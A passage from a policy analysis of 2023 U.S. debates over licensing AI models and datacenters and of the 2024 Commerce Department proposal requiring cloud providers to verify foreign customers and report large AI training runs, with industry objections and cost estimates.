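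Smith also had a reply to Dally that did not depend on the supply chain. He said that a company or country should be clear about how it wants its technology used, even if a competitor will make the sale instead. He thought the best reason to lose business was that the customers would have used the technology to abuse people's rights. That is a reasonable principle for refusing a particular customer, but it is less helpful to a government that wants to know whether its rule will prevent the abuse or merely send the customer to another supplier.

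### Could anyone enforce a license?

Ossoff worried that a trained model is easy to move. Dally agreed and said that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a big USB drive. The 175 billion parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is small enough for such a drive.

He concluded that governments could effectively regulate the use of models but would struggle to regulate their creation, since developers could train them in a datacenter anywhere. He is right about hospitals and banks, which offer their services openly, have regulators and would not risk their business by hiding an unlicensed chatbot. For criminals or a hostile state, use is harder to regulate than creation, because they can run a copied model out of sight, and a drive holding its parameters is much easier to hide than the datacenter that trained it.

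This suggests using different controls for different dangers. Licensing by use suits risks like bad medical advice from a legitimate company. A datacenter license, or at least a duty to report large training runs, makes more sense for models that could do great harm in the wrong hands. Neither covers foreign datacenters, and Dally thought strict American rules would drive talented developers abroad.

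Smith proposed combining the datacenter license with export controls. In his example, the American government had some doubts about a country but might let Nvidia send chips there if they went to a trusted company's datacenter, "licensed, even here, for that use". The operator would check its customers, keep the model secure and forbid certain uses. The export license would give Washington leverage over a foreign operator that a domestic license would not. It would also favor companies that Washington already trusts, and Microsoft could expect to be one of them.

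Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University and the third witness, doubted that regulators could track AI all the way from development to use, and he feared the level of surveillance that trying would require. He also complained more broadly that companies turn audits and certifications into box-checking exercises. A license based on such checks could become a formality too. He preferred legal duties, liability and bans on some uses, such as biometric surveillance in public places.

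### Open models and small companies

Licensing is especially difficult for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Smith admitted in his written testimony that Congress would have to consider how licensing would affect them, and he gave senators an example at the hearing. An academic might build an open model that does only four things well and needs far fewer chips than GPT-4. If one of those could help someone create a dangerous virus, the model would need safeguards despite its small size.

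A computing threshold would miss this model because training it would look like any other medium-sized job. A capability threshold might catch it, but only after someone had tested it. Smith said Microsoft was building safety architecture into its datacenters so that open models could run there without causing such harm. That would protect the public from people who use the model on Microsoft's machines. But someone who wanted to make a virus could download the model and run it on unlicensed servers or, if it were small enough, on their own equipment.

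Smith and Dally both worried about shutting out small developers. Smith did not want licenses to be so hard to get that only a few big companies could hold them, or so broad that people needed one for harmless work. Dally wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models without "huge barriers", and thought AI start-ups could be regulated like any other business. Neither estimated what a license would cost, so senators could not tell whether Smith's scheme would limit licenses to a few big companies.

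Both men also had commercial reasons for their views, though this doesn't make either argument wrong. Each company recommended the kind of license that would burden it least. Microsoft could afford a datacenter license more easily than a small rival could. Nvidia benefits when many companies in many countries buy chips, and Dally told Hawley that American policy should keep markets open worldwide.

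Small hosting companies and specialist AI clouds, the firms with the most to lose from datacenter licensing, had no witnesses at the May or September hearing. Senators heard from a hyperscaler that wanted licensed datacenters and a chipmaker that did not mention them.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on July 21, 2023, while Congress was discussing licenses. Nvidia, IBM, Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce and three other companies joined them on the day of the September hearing. According to Nvidia, the White House presented the commitments as a way to make AI safer until regulations were in place.

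As Smith summarized them, the companies promised to:

- test frontier models for dangers before release, using people who try to make them misbehave
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their systems against hackers and disloyal employees
- encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses
- help people recognize AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
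- study the risks to society
- use AI to work on major social problems.

The commitments overlapped with Microsoft's proposed licenses on testing and security, but a company that broke them would not lose a license. They also applied only to models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4, so they imposed few requirements on products in use at the time.

The companies' promises included none of the four gatekeeper duties. The companies did not agree to verify the customers who rented their chips, report those customers' training runs to the government or turn anyone away, and nobody needed a license to operate. They did promise to share information about risks, but a developer could do that without reporting a customer, for example by warning its competitors about a new way to trick a chatbot.

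A company's position on licensing therefore can't be inferred from its signature on the White House commitments. Microsoft and OpenAI wanted licenses for powerful models, IBM opposed a new AI regulator and Nvidia preferred licenses for particular uses, yet all four signed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta also signed, but none of them had a witness at the May or September hearing, and their signatures don't show what they thought about licensing either. This includes whether Amazon and Google supported or opposed Microsoft's plan, under which both would have needed datacenter licenses.

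Microsoft went further than the commitments by promising to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and to confirm to customers that it had done so. Smith suggested that Congress could make federal contractors do the same for AI that affects people's rights or their access to important services. This approach would rely on the government's power as a buyer, so it would not require a licensing agency or affect companies that do not sell to the government.

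### Company positions in 2023

| Company | Licensing of models | Licensing of datacenters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | For, in the case of highly capable models; mostly a license to deploy | For, with security standards, customer checks and safety brakes | Smith; U.S. Senate |
| OpenAI | For, with an agency that could revoke licenses | No mention in accounts of Altman's proposal, which came before Microsoft's | Fortune; Gizmodo |
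| IBM | Opposed a new AI regulator; wanted rules for specific uses | No mention in accounts of Montgomery's testimony, which came before Microsoft's proposal | SecurityWeek; Gizmodo |
| Nvidia | For licensing AI services in high-risk sectors; doubted that governments could regulate training | Silent | Dally; U.S. Senate |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Cannot be inferred from the White House commitments | Cannot be inferred from the White House commitments | NVIDIA |

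## What the 2024 Commerce proposal would have required

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, proposed in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large AI models that could help hackers. None of the voluntary commitments of 2023 had required providers to check who was renting their machines. Cloud companies objected to much of the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

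### From hackers to AI training

The proposal's title doesn't mention AI because it began as a measure against hackers. President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. It dealt with foreign hackers who rent an American server, attack from it and give it up before investigators can get the provider's records. Hackers who rent through a foreign reseller are even harder to trace. *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (O'Brien, 2021) called this a longstanding loophole that the order would close.

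Trump gave Commerce 180 days to propose identity checks and a way to restrict dangerous customers, but Commerce took three years. It held a consultation in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Some commenters argued that skilled hackers would get past any identity check.

President Biden added AI training in *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023), which directed Commerce to require a report when a foreigner uses an American cloud to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The order also extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers.

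Both presidents relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden told Congress that his order addressed the emergency over foreign hacking declared in 2015. This legal basis explains two limits of the rule. It covers only foreign customers, so an American developer could train any model on an American cloud without being reported. It also defines the models of concern by their use in cyberattacks, although biological weapons worried many supporters of regulation at least as much.

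### Who and what the rule covers

| Term | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US IaaS provider | Any American person or company that offers IaaS, including American resellers | Foreign subsidiaries of American companies |
| Foreign reseller | A foreign person or company that rents IaaS to supply it to others | American resellers, which count as providers |
| Foreign customer | Anyone who contracts for an account and is not a US person | US citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States |
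| IaaS product | Processing, storage, networks and similar resources on which customers run their own software, including free trials | Registration of domain names |

The definition of an IaaS product has no minimum size. Commerce read it broadly enough to cover content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers, and the services that translate web addresses into numerical ones. Covering these services makes sense for Trump's order because hackers can use them, but nobody could train a large AI model on them. A small web host with a few foreign customers would therefore need an identity program because of a risk unrelated to AI.

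Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, though Commerce acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell cloud services.

Commerce left American cloud companies' foreign subsidiaries out of the proposal after commenters argued that including them would exceed Trump's order. This may leave a gap, because a customer abroad could sign with a company's Irish subsidiary instead of its American parent. The subsidiary might still count as a foreign reseller if it rented out its parent's machines, but Commerce didn't address this.

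### The customer identification program

Each provider would write a customer identification program (CIP), suited to its size and risks, and follow it. The provider would first have to find out whether each customer was foreign, so it would have to question Americans too. From foreign customers it would collect:

- name and address, and the places from which they will use the service
- means and source of payment
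- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses they use to reach the account, with dates and times
- for a company, its country of incorporation and its beneficial owners.

A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control of the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The provider would have had to verify the customer and its beneficial owners, using documents or other methods, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but Commerce dropped them as too burdensome.

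Commerce's proposal would have required providers to verify customers before opening an account. Yet it would also have required providers to set terms for customers who used an account while verification continued, and Commerce asked the public whether to allow such use at all. If verification failed, the provider would have followed its own program in deciding whether to refuse the customer, watch the account more closely or close it.

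These checks are narrower than a bank's because the required information doesn't include what the customer plans to do with the machines. Commerce assumed in its cost estimate that providers would check names against government lists of known hackers, though the rule doesn't require it.

Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Every year they would have had to certify to Commerce that their program met the standard, describe their tools for detecting abuse and large training runs, list their foreign resellers and account for any foreign customers they had failed to verify. They would not have had to send Commerce a list of verified customers, so a case like Shenzhen University's could have stayed hidden unless the university trained a model large enough to report.

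Commerce put the proposal's total cost at between about $271,000 and $172 million a year. It allowed about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, to check each new account, and assumed 100 to 1,000 new accounts per provider. A hyperscaler probably opens far more. At that rate, checking 100,000 accounts a year would cost $3.9 million, which a hyperscaler could easily afford. But Commerce counted only staff time, not new software or any business that providers might lose.

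### The exemption for deterring abuse

A provider could ask Commerce to exempt it from the customer identification requirements if it had a good program for deterring abuse. The program would define warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. It would set out responses, which might include contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. Before deciding, Commerce would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. Commerce would count it in a provider's favor if the provider helped investigators or joined a group of providers that shares data on threats.

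The exemption would suit a company that already monitors its network for attacks and would rather check customers' behavior than their identity documents. It would be less useful to a provider with AI customers, which would still have to report AI training. Those reports would have to include the customer's name, owners and payment details, so the provider would need to collect that information anyway.

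### Reporting a training run

A provider would have had to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a covered model. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements in Key Technology Sectors*, knowledge included awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and Commerce could infer that awareness from willful blindness. A provider therefore couldn't have avoided reporting by deliberately not asking what a customer would use the chips for.

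The phrase "could result" makes the duty even broader. A foreign weather service might rent enough chips to train a covered model but use them only for forecasts. The provider would have to decide whether such training was likely enough to report, and the heavy penalties would push it toward reporting.

Commerce's definition covered models that could help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing passwords or spreading disinformation, but it did not specify a minimum size. In practice, a model would count if it met technical conditions that Commerce would publish later in interpretive rules. The conditions might include the amount of computing used in training. Agencies can normally issue interpretive rules without public comment, so Commerce could update the conditions as the technology changed. But companies had to comment on the reporting duty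 without knowing whether it would cover a few customers or thousands.

Commerce gave four examples of reportable deals. In the simplest, a foreign company signs a contract to train a covered model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign developer, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model. A deal could also become reportable after training has begun, if changes to the training or new findings about the model mean that it meets the definition of a covered model.

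In the last example, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines housed in someone else's building. The company must report, but the building's owner does not have to. Microsoft's proposed datacenter license would instead have regulated the facility's operator.

The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of AI chip. A provider could take most of this from its contract and billing records. The report would also have to describe how the trained weights are protected and disclose security incidents from the past four years, including any in which someone gained unauthorized access to weights or source code. Normally only the customer knows this, so the provider would have to ask and then certify the whole report as "true, correct, and complete" without being able to check the answers.

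### One customer, two routes

Suppose Commerce has set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and a Brazilian start-up wants to rent 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, enough for about that many. The founder owns 60 percent of the company, an investment fund owns 30 percent and employees own the rest.

If the start-up rents directly from an American provider, the provider collects its details and verifies the company and the founder. The fund is not an individual, so the provider must find out whether any one person controls its 30 percent stake. Once it has verified everyone, it opens the account.

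The provider then has 15 days from the transaction, or from learning of it, to report to Commerce. Commerce's definition of a transaction includes proposed deals, so the report may be due before training starts. If Commerce asks further questions, the provider has another 15 days to answer. The start-up does not need permission and can keep training while Commerce reads the report. If it had rented only 2,000 chips, the provider would still have verified its identity but would probably have had nothing to report.

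Suppose the start-up rents the same chips through a Portuguese reseller. American regulators have little direct power over a Portuguese company, so the proposed rule works through the American provider, which may supply only resellers that run a satisfactory customer identification program. The reseller verifies the start-up and keeps the records, so the provider need not hold the start-up's identity documents. The provider must certify the reseller's program every year and give Commerce a copy of the program within ten days of a request.

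The reseller would have had to report the training to the provider within 15 days, and the provider would have had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. A reseller that discovered in the third month that the work was AI training would still have had 15 days to report it, but the provider would already have missed its deadline. Commerce probably didn't intend this conflict.

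A provider with evidence that a reseller had no working customer identification program would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller hadn't fixed the problem. If a reseller failed to submit AI reports, the provider would have had to warn it first, then suspend service if the failures continued.

An American reseller would count as a provider. It would itself have to verify the start-up's identity and report to Commerce, though it could adopt the larger provider's customer identification program (CIP) to save work.

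### Barring customers and countries

The Commerce secretary could also order providers to refuse or set conditions on accounts, through two "special measures" taken from Trump's order. One would apply to particular foreigners who had used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity or supplied them to people who did. The other would apply to customers in an entire country if a significant number of people there were doing either. The secretary would first consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business and to American providers' competitiveness. The secretary could impose a measure for up to a year and then renew it.

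Commerce gave conflicting dates for when a measure would take effect. In its introduction to the rule, it gave the date as 30 days after publication. Under the rule itself, the secretary would impose the measure immediately, but no provider would have to act for 180 days. Trump's order counted the 180 days from the final regulations, so the drafters may have attached the delay to the wrong event. The difference matters because a hacker with six months' notice could move elsewhere.

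Commerce could not use either measure to bar the Brazilian start-up merely for training a powerful model, since both depend on malicious cyber activity. It could review the deal under its existing authority over information technology transactions, some of which it can prohibit. The AI report would inform the government, but stopping the training would require a separate legal step.

Providers that broke the rule would face a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the start-up's rental would cost about $259 million, so failing to report it could cost the provider about $518 million. Willful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

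### Why this was not a license

Of the four gatekeeper duties, verifying customers' identities would have applied to the most companies. Only the few providers with very large foreign AI customers would have had to report on them. Providers would have had to refuse service when the secretary ordered it or when a reseller broke the rules, but most other decisions to refuse service were left to each provider's own customer identification program. The proposal would not have required providers to hold a license to operate.

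The proposal came closest to licensing in requiring new providers to notify Commerce of their customer identification program (CIP) before serving their first foreign customer, though they would not have had to wait for an answer. Commerce could have inspected a program later and demanded changes, but it could not have withdrawn a provider's general permission to do business, because providers would not have needed one. Commerce also asked the public whether it should "receive and approve all CIPs". If approval had become a condition of serving foreign customers, it would have worked much like a license for that part of the business, though without the security standards that Microsoft wanted for datacenters.

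## What cloud firms told Commerce about the proposal

Commerce received 522 comments by the April 29, 2024 deadline, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some commenters wanted Commerce to abandon the disclosure requirements, and others to narrow them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, datacenters and domain registrars, submitted about 40 pages arguing that Commerce should withdraw the rule.

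The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, signed a joint letter with ten other groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council (CCIA, 2024). An association's members may not agree with every argument in a letter it signs, so the letter is weak evidence of what any one large cloud provider thought.

Microsoft and Amazon also commented in their own names. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that Microsoft wanted to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" so that providers would collect less from their customers. It also reports that Amazon Web Services raised security issues and that the software trade group BSA wanted a cheaper rule aimed more narrowly at foreign ownership.

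### Which services the rule would cover

Commerce proposed to cover services that let customers run software that is "not predefined". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that Commerce had defined neither "software" nor "predefined". Read broadly, the proposal would require a company that hosts blogs or stores family photos to verify its customers. Commerce encouraged that reading by naming content delivery networks and proxy services, which pass a user's traffic through another server. Customers of these services mostly choose settings or supply files for copying, and don't install their own programs.

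Commerce was also unsure how many companies its proposal would regulate. It took its upper estimate of 1,837 from a census category for telecommunications resellers. The Coalition pointed to the category for computing infrastructure and web hosting, which had more than 17,000 entities in 2021. Many of those may not rent out servers in the sense Commerce meant, but the category is much closer to the business Commerce described.

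Some groups outside the cloud industry wanted a broad rule. According to the Coalition, the Motion Picture Association argued in 2022 that it should cover domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. Film studios presumably hoped identity checks would help them find the owners of pirate sites.

It makes sense for a rule against hacking to be broad, since an attacker can work from one cheap server. The AI part didn't need to be as broad, and Commerce could have written it for only the few providers that have thousands of chips.

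CCIA and its co-signers asked Commerce to split the rule in two for a different reason, to get more time to rework the AI reports. A split would also have made the scope easier to settle. The Coalition suggested limiting "software" to programs that can harm other systems, and "not predefined" to cases where the customer has complete control over the program. The rule would then not cover a blog host that offers a menu of templates.

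### Checking Americans to find foreigners

The proposed identity checks applied to foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argued that providers would therefore have to verify every customer. The Coalition likened this to requiring "everyone in effect to get a license to use the Internet".

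Both relied on *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives that advises the White House. NSTAC found no method that could quickly and accurately separate foreign from domestic abusers across large numbers of routine online sales. The think tank ITIF quoted this finding in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). NSTAC also warned that extra rules for foreigners would give attackers another reason to pose as Americans.

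Collecting more identity data also creates risks. CCIA expected the proposal to conflict with 16 state privacy laws and with the European Union's data protection law, which requires companies to collect no more data than they need. It feared that foreign governments would demand the records, or copy the rule to identify dissidents and journalists. It also noted that the Justice Department was trying to keep large collections of Americans' data away from hostile countries while Commerce was about to create more such collections.

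Groups outside the cloud industry shared some of these worries. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) expressed concern about collecting and disclosing user information. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argued that the rule threatened free speech online.

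Commerce could answer that it had asked only for a "reasonable belief" about a customer's identity and had let providers adjust their checks to the risk, so a provider might ask very little of someone renting a small server. But a cautious provider would probably ask for too much, because Commerce gave no example of a sufficient check and a single violation could bring a civil penalty of $250,000.

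The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed that, for products sold to larger customers, a provider could treat someone as American if they had an American internet address, gave an American billing address or stated that they were American. This would spare most Americans extra questions, but it would let in any foreign hacker with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. According to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, foreign hackers rent American servers partly to get a domestic internet address. Under the Coalition's test, a hacker could use the address of one rented server to sign up for the next.

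The objection is much weaker for AI training. A company that rents 60,000 chips negotiates a contract first, so asking where it is incorporated adds little work.

### What a provider can know about training

The Coalition argued that providers "have no way of knowing" when customers are training an AI model. That claim is too strong, because invoices and physical signs such as power draw give a provider some idea of what a customer is running.

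Voci (2024), who co-wrote the US Chamber of Commerce's comment, proposed that providers report a foreign customer only if it trained a model on the most advanced export-controlled chips and used a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations, within a limited period, such as three months. He called these the only criteria "into which a provider normally will have visibility". The Chamber's members include global cloud companies, so its comment is good evidence that the industry could have accepted some kind of reporting requirement.

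The time limit excludes customers who reach 10²⁶ operations only after years of ordinary work, but it also creates a gap for developers who train more slowly. A developer that needs 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days could instead rent 30,000 for 180 days. It would then perform only half of the 10²⁶ operations in any three months, so the provider would report nothing. A longer period would close most of this gap but cause more false alarms.

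CCIA and its co-signers called reporting how customers train and protect their models unworkable, since providers don't normally know this. Voci wanted the report limited to the amount of computing and the type of infrastructure. He was probably only contrasting these facts with the sensitive ones. Taken literally, his limit would exclude the customer's name, and the report would be of little use without it.

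The Coalition preferred certifications, in which the customer would tell the provider whether its model met Commerce's definition and the provider could rely on the answer. Certifications are sensible for technical details that only the customer knows, but they're a poor way to find a developer who wants to stay hidden, because that developer would lie. Commerce could have required a report based on billing records whenever a customer passed the computing limit, whatever the customer said, and used certifications only to fill in the rest.

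The joint letter and Voci also raised the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars cloud providers from disclosing customer records without legal process. Voci noted that the act makes an exception when the customer consents. A provider could perhaps write that consent into its contracts, but a court might doubt that consent is voluntary when every provider must require it. Commerce needed to explain how the two laws interact.

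### Customers who belong to a reseller

A provider may have to get a customer's details from the reseller that signed the customer up. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that a customer list is among a reseller's most valuable assets. If a reseller gives its list to the provider, the provider may start selling to those customers directly.

Commerce had already met part of this objection by letting foreign resellers keep their own customer records. But resellers would still have sent their reports on AI training to Commerce through the American provider, which would have learned the names of their biggest AI customers. Letting resellers report directly to Commerce would have kept those names from the provider, but would also have made it harder for the provider to notice when a reseller failed to report.

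NSTAC found that resellers account for a tiny percentage of total sales, and foreign resellers for even less. But attackers target resellers because their security is often weaker, and one stolen administrator account can give access to dozens of customers' accounts. Some resellers don't collect or keep identity or payment information at all, so a rule that exempted them would leave an obvious way around it.

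The Coalition also wanted Commerce to clarify who counts as a reseller. A firm that rents servers to run its own résumé-checking website, for example, sells a different product, and its users can't install software on the servers. Commerce's definition of a reseller account seemed to exclude such a firm, but elsewhere the proposal used the word "reseller" without that limit.

### Would identity checks stop hackers?

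In September 2023, four months before Commerce published its proposal, NSTAC concluded that verifying foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign attackers' abuse of American infrastructure. Nearly every industry comment relied on this finding. Attackers could use stolen identities and American telephone numbers and internet addresses, and NSTAC expected the market in stolen identities to grow as a result. They could also break into a legitimate customer's machines without opening an account. CCIA gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that hid its attacks by taking over other people's routers and cameras.

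Companies that would have had to obey the rule did much of the work on the report. According to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*, Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, and Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, co-wrote the report with significant support from Jordana Siegel of Amazon Web Services. The subcommittee's membership list also includes employees of Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Cloudflare, telephone companies, security firms and a bank, as well as two officials from the government's cybersecurity agency. An Amazon spokesperson said Schmidt had acted as a member of NSTAC and that the full committee had approved the recommendations unanimously.

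NSTAC's finding that identity checks were "unlikely to decrease" abuse is an informed judgment by people in the industry rather than a measured result. Their interests don't make the finding wrong, but the evidence behind it is thin. NSTAC relied on briefings, and it admitted that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the choices and that nobody understood how common the abuse was. Some of the officials who briefed it thought identity checks would make threats easier to monitor, while another had no data on whether they would help.

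The Biden administration was unimpressed, and a senior official told The Record that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are, especially when those customers could abuse the service. Mark Montgomery, who had directed a cybersecurity commission created by Congress, called the report disappointing and worried that it would be "hard to tell the cloud computing industry to do anything". Bryson Bort, the founder of a security start-up, thought identity checks add a step for attackers without solving the problem.

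Bort's view seems about right, because an identity check that skilled attackers can get past still stops others. Commerce also wanted records that investigators could use after an attack, and even a customer with a false identity can leave a payment or an internet address to trace. The industry's case would have been stronger if it had shown that these records were useless, not only that skilled attackers could get past the check.

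NSTAC was also judging a different plan from the one Commerce published. It considered Trump's 2021 order, which would have had providers collect national identification numbers, a requirement Commerce later dropped. NSTAC was asked about hackers and made no finding on AI training. A hacker can open an account with a stolen credit card and abandon it within hours. An AI developer needs thousands of chips for weeks and has to pay an enormous bill, so it can't easily hide behind a stolen card, though it might use a front company, as chip smugglers do.

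Microsoft helped write the critical NSTAC report, but two weeks before NSTAC approved it, the company's Brad Smith told senators that operators of AI datacenters should know their customers as a condition of their license. The difference in scope helps explain the two positions, since the operators Smith described would have a small number of very large customers, while Trump's order covered everyone who rented a server.

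### Did Commerce have the power?

CCIA and the Coalition argued that forcing providers to verify Americans would regulate purely domestic sales, and that the rule's legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, doesn't allow this. Commerce could reply that it can't regulate foreign customers unless providers ask customers whether they are foreign. That reply is reasonable if the question is short, but less convincing if providers must collect an American's documents and keep them for years.

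The act also bars the president from regulating the flow of information across borders, even indirectly. This is a much more serious problem for a rule that covers content delivery networks and proxies, whose business is moving information, than for a rule about renting chips to train a model. The practical case against the proposal was also strongest for the services furthest from AI.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's strongest legal objection was that the proposal included no computing threshold for AI training. Commerce planned to set the threshold later in interpretive rules, without public comment. Courts let agencies skip public comment on such rules only when they explain what an existing text already means. Because the proposal gave no amount of computing, a later rule setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations would create the duty rather than explain it, and the public would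 have a right to comment. Commerce could have fixed this by publishing a threshold and inviting comments, but later updates would then have been slower.

No court tested any of these arguments, because Commerce had not issued a final rule for anyone to challenge.

### What 100,000 checks would cost

Commerce estimated that each customer check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Coalition responded with a 2022 Fenergo survey of global banks, in which a single know-your-customer review cost between $500 and $4,500. For a provider with 100,000 customers to check, the total would be $3.9 million at Commerce's estimate and between $50 million and $450 million at the banks' costs.

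| Cost per check | Where the figure comes from | Cost of 100,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| $39 | Commerce | $3.9 million |
| $500 | Low end of the bank survey, cited by the Internet Infrastructure Coalition | $50 million |
| $4,500 | High end of the same survey | $450 million |

The bank figures are a poor guide to the work of reviewing an ordinary cloud customer. The reviews in the survey took from 31 to 210 days, far longer than opening a personal checking account, so they probably concern business clients with complicated ownership. The banks also had between 500 and 3,000 employees on this work, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even a bank with 500 employees and 4,000 reviews a month would complete only eight per employee. Banks must also learn the purpose of the customer relationship, which Commerce did not require.

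But Commerce's $39 is too low for some customers. Twenty minutes might be enough to check an individual's name and payment card, but it won't be enough to find out who controls a foreign company through two holding companies and an investment fund. If 99,000 of the provider's customers are simple and cost $39 each, and the other 1,000 are companies that need a $4,500 review, the total is about $8.4 million, more than twice Commerce's figure and far below the Coalition's. These proportions are a guess, but some mixture like this is more realistic than a single price for everyone.

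The industry also rejected the comparison with banks in one argument and relied on it in another. Voci told Commerce not to compare cloud checks with bank checks, because banks have international standards and cloud providers don't. In the same comment, he pointed to the size of banks' compliance teams as a sign of the rule's cost. If the two businesses are too different for banks' experience to show that the checks work, that experience is also weak evidence of what they would cost. NSTAC had looked for data comparing the two and found none.

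For a small provider, the cost of setting up the system matters more than the cost of each check. One member of the Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million, because its sign-up pages were not built to examine identity documents. A $1 million setup cost is $10 per customer for a provider with 100,000 customers, but $1,000 per customer for one with 1,000. The estimate comes from a single unnamed company that opposed the rule, but some setup cost is certain, and Commerce had counted only staff time.

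### What the companies wanted instead

The companies' main alternative was the proposal's own exemption for providers with a good program for deterring abuse, which they wanted to make the normal route. Such a program monitors what customers do, for instance by comparing an account's activity with its past behavior, so it can catch an attacker whose identity documents look perfect. The Coalition pointed out that Microsoft and the Information Technology Industry Council had described similar methods to Commerce in 2021. ITIF had also made much the same case against identity checks in its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021), calling them complex and a source of new risks.

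The exemption was flawed as Commerce wrote it. CCIA noted that Commerce set itself no deadline for deciding on an application and could revoke an exemption at any time, with no notice or appeal. A company could spend heavily on its program, lose the exemption and have to start again. The Coalition also found one requirement circular. A program had to consider suspicious identity documents as a warning sign, but a provider sees identity documents only if it collects them.

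Voci wanted Commerce to give written reasons for refusing an application, allow appeals, and give providers at least two years after its decision to set up identity checks. He also wanted providers to be exempt from the checks while they waited. A right of appeal is fair, but together these terms would let a provider with a weak program apply, be refused, appeal and still have two more years before it had to verify anyone.

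Companies could also share a program. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told Commerce that it was studying a consortium through which providers might qualify for the exemption. It published *Deterring the Abuse of US IaaS Providers* (2025) the following February. A consortium could suit small firms that can't afford their own threat analysts, if the larger members were willing to share their tools.

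The Coalition also asked for safe harbors, fixed steps that would protect a provider from penalties. Providers could use them if they reserved the right to suspend customers for illegal use. Products sold to the mass market would need no identity checks. For other products, a provider could accept a foreign individual's own statement of identity unless it had a specific reason to doubt it. The provider would have to ask a foreign company for its owners' names at least twice around sign-up, and again each year.

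Fixed steps would help small firms, which can't pay lawyers to guess what Commerce considers reasonable. But these steps would remove most of the rule, because a foreign company could ignore two emails about its owners and keep its account, and the provider would still have complied. Commerce could have kept fixed steps and required more for large customers, for example by barring any customer from renting thousands of advanced chips until the provider knew who owned that customer.

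Voci's comment and the joint letter also proposed limiting AI reports to customers from "countries of concern", and Voci wanted the same limit on identity checks. This would have removed the friction with allies that NSTAC worried about. It would also have excluded the Brazilian start-up with 60,000 chips. It might have missed a Chinese company that rented through a subsidiary in an unlisted country too, unless the rule covered customers based on who owned them.

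### Where large and small providers differed

The industry disliked the proposed customer identification program, which posed a greater threat to small providers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to withdraw the rule or, failing that, to exempt mass-market products. Microsoft argued for a more targeted rule that would require providers to collect less data. This was consistent with its 2023 position that AI datacenter operators should know their customers, since it had never asked for identity checks on everyone who rents a server.

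The industry's preferred alternative, an exemption for providers with abuse-deterrence programs, would probably have suited large companies best. Hyperscalers already have staff who hunt for attackers on their networks, and they could describe that work when applying. NSTAC found that small and medium-sized providers often lack even basic tools against fraud and stolen accounts. For them, a strict abuse-deterrence program might cost more than checking identities. Voci suggested adjusting the identity checks to a provider's size and risk, which would help small firms but might draw attackers to the providers with the fewest checks.

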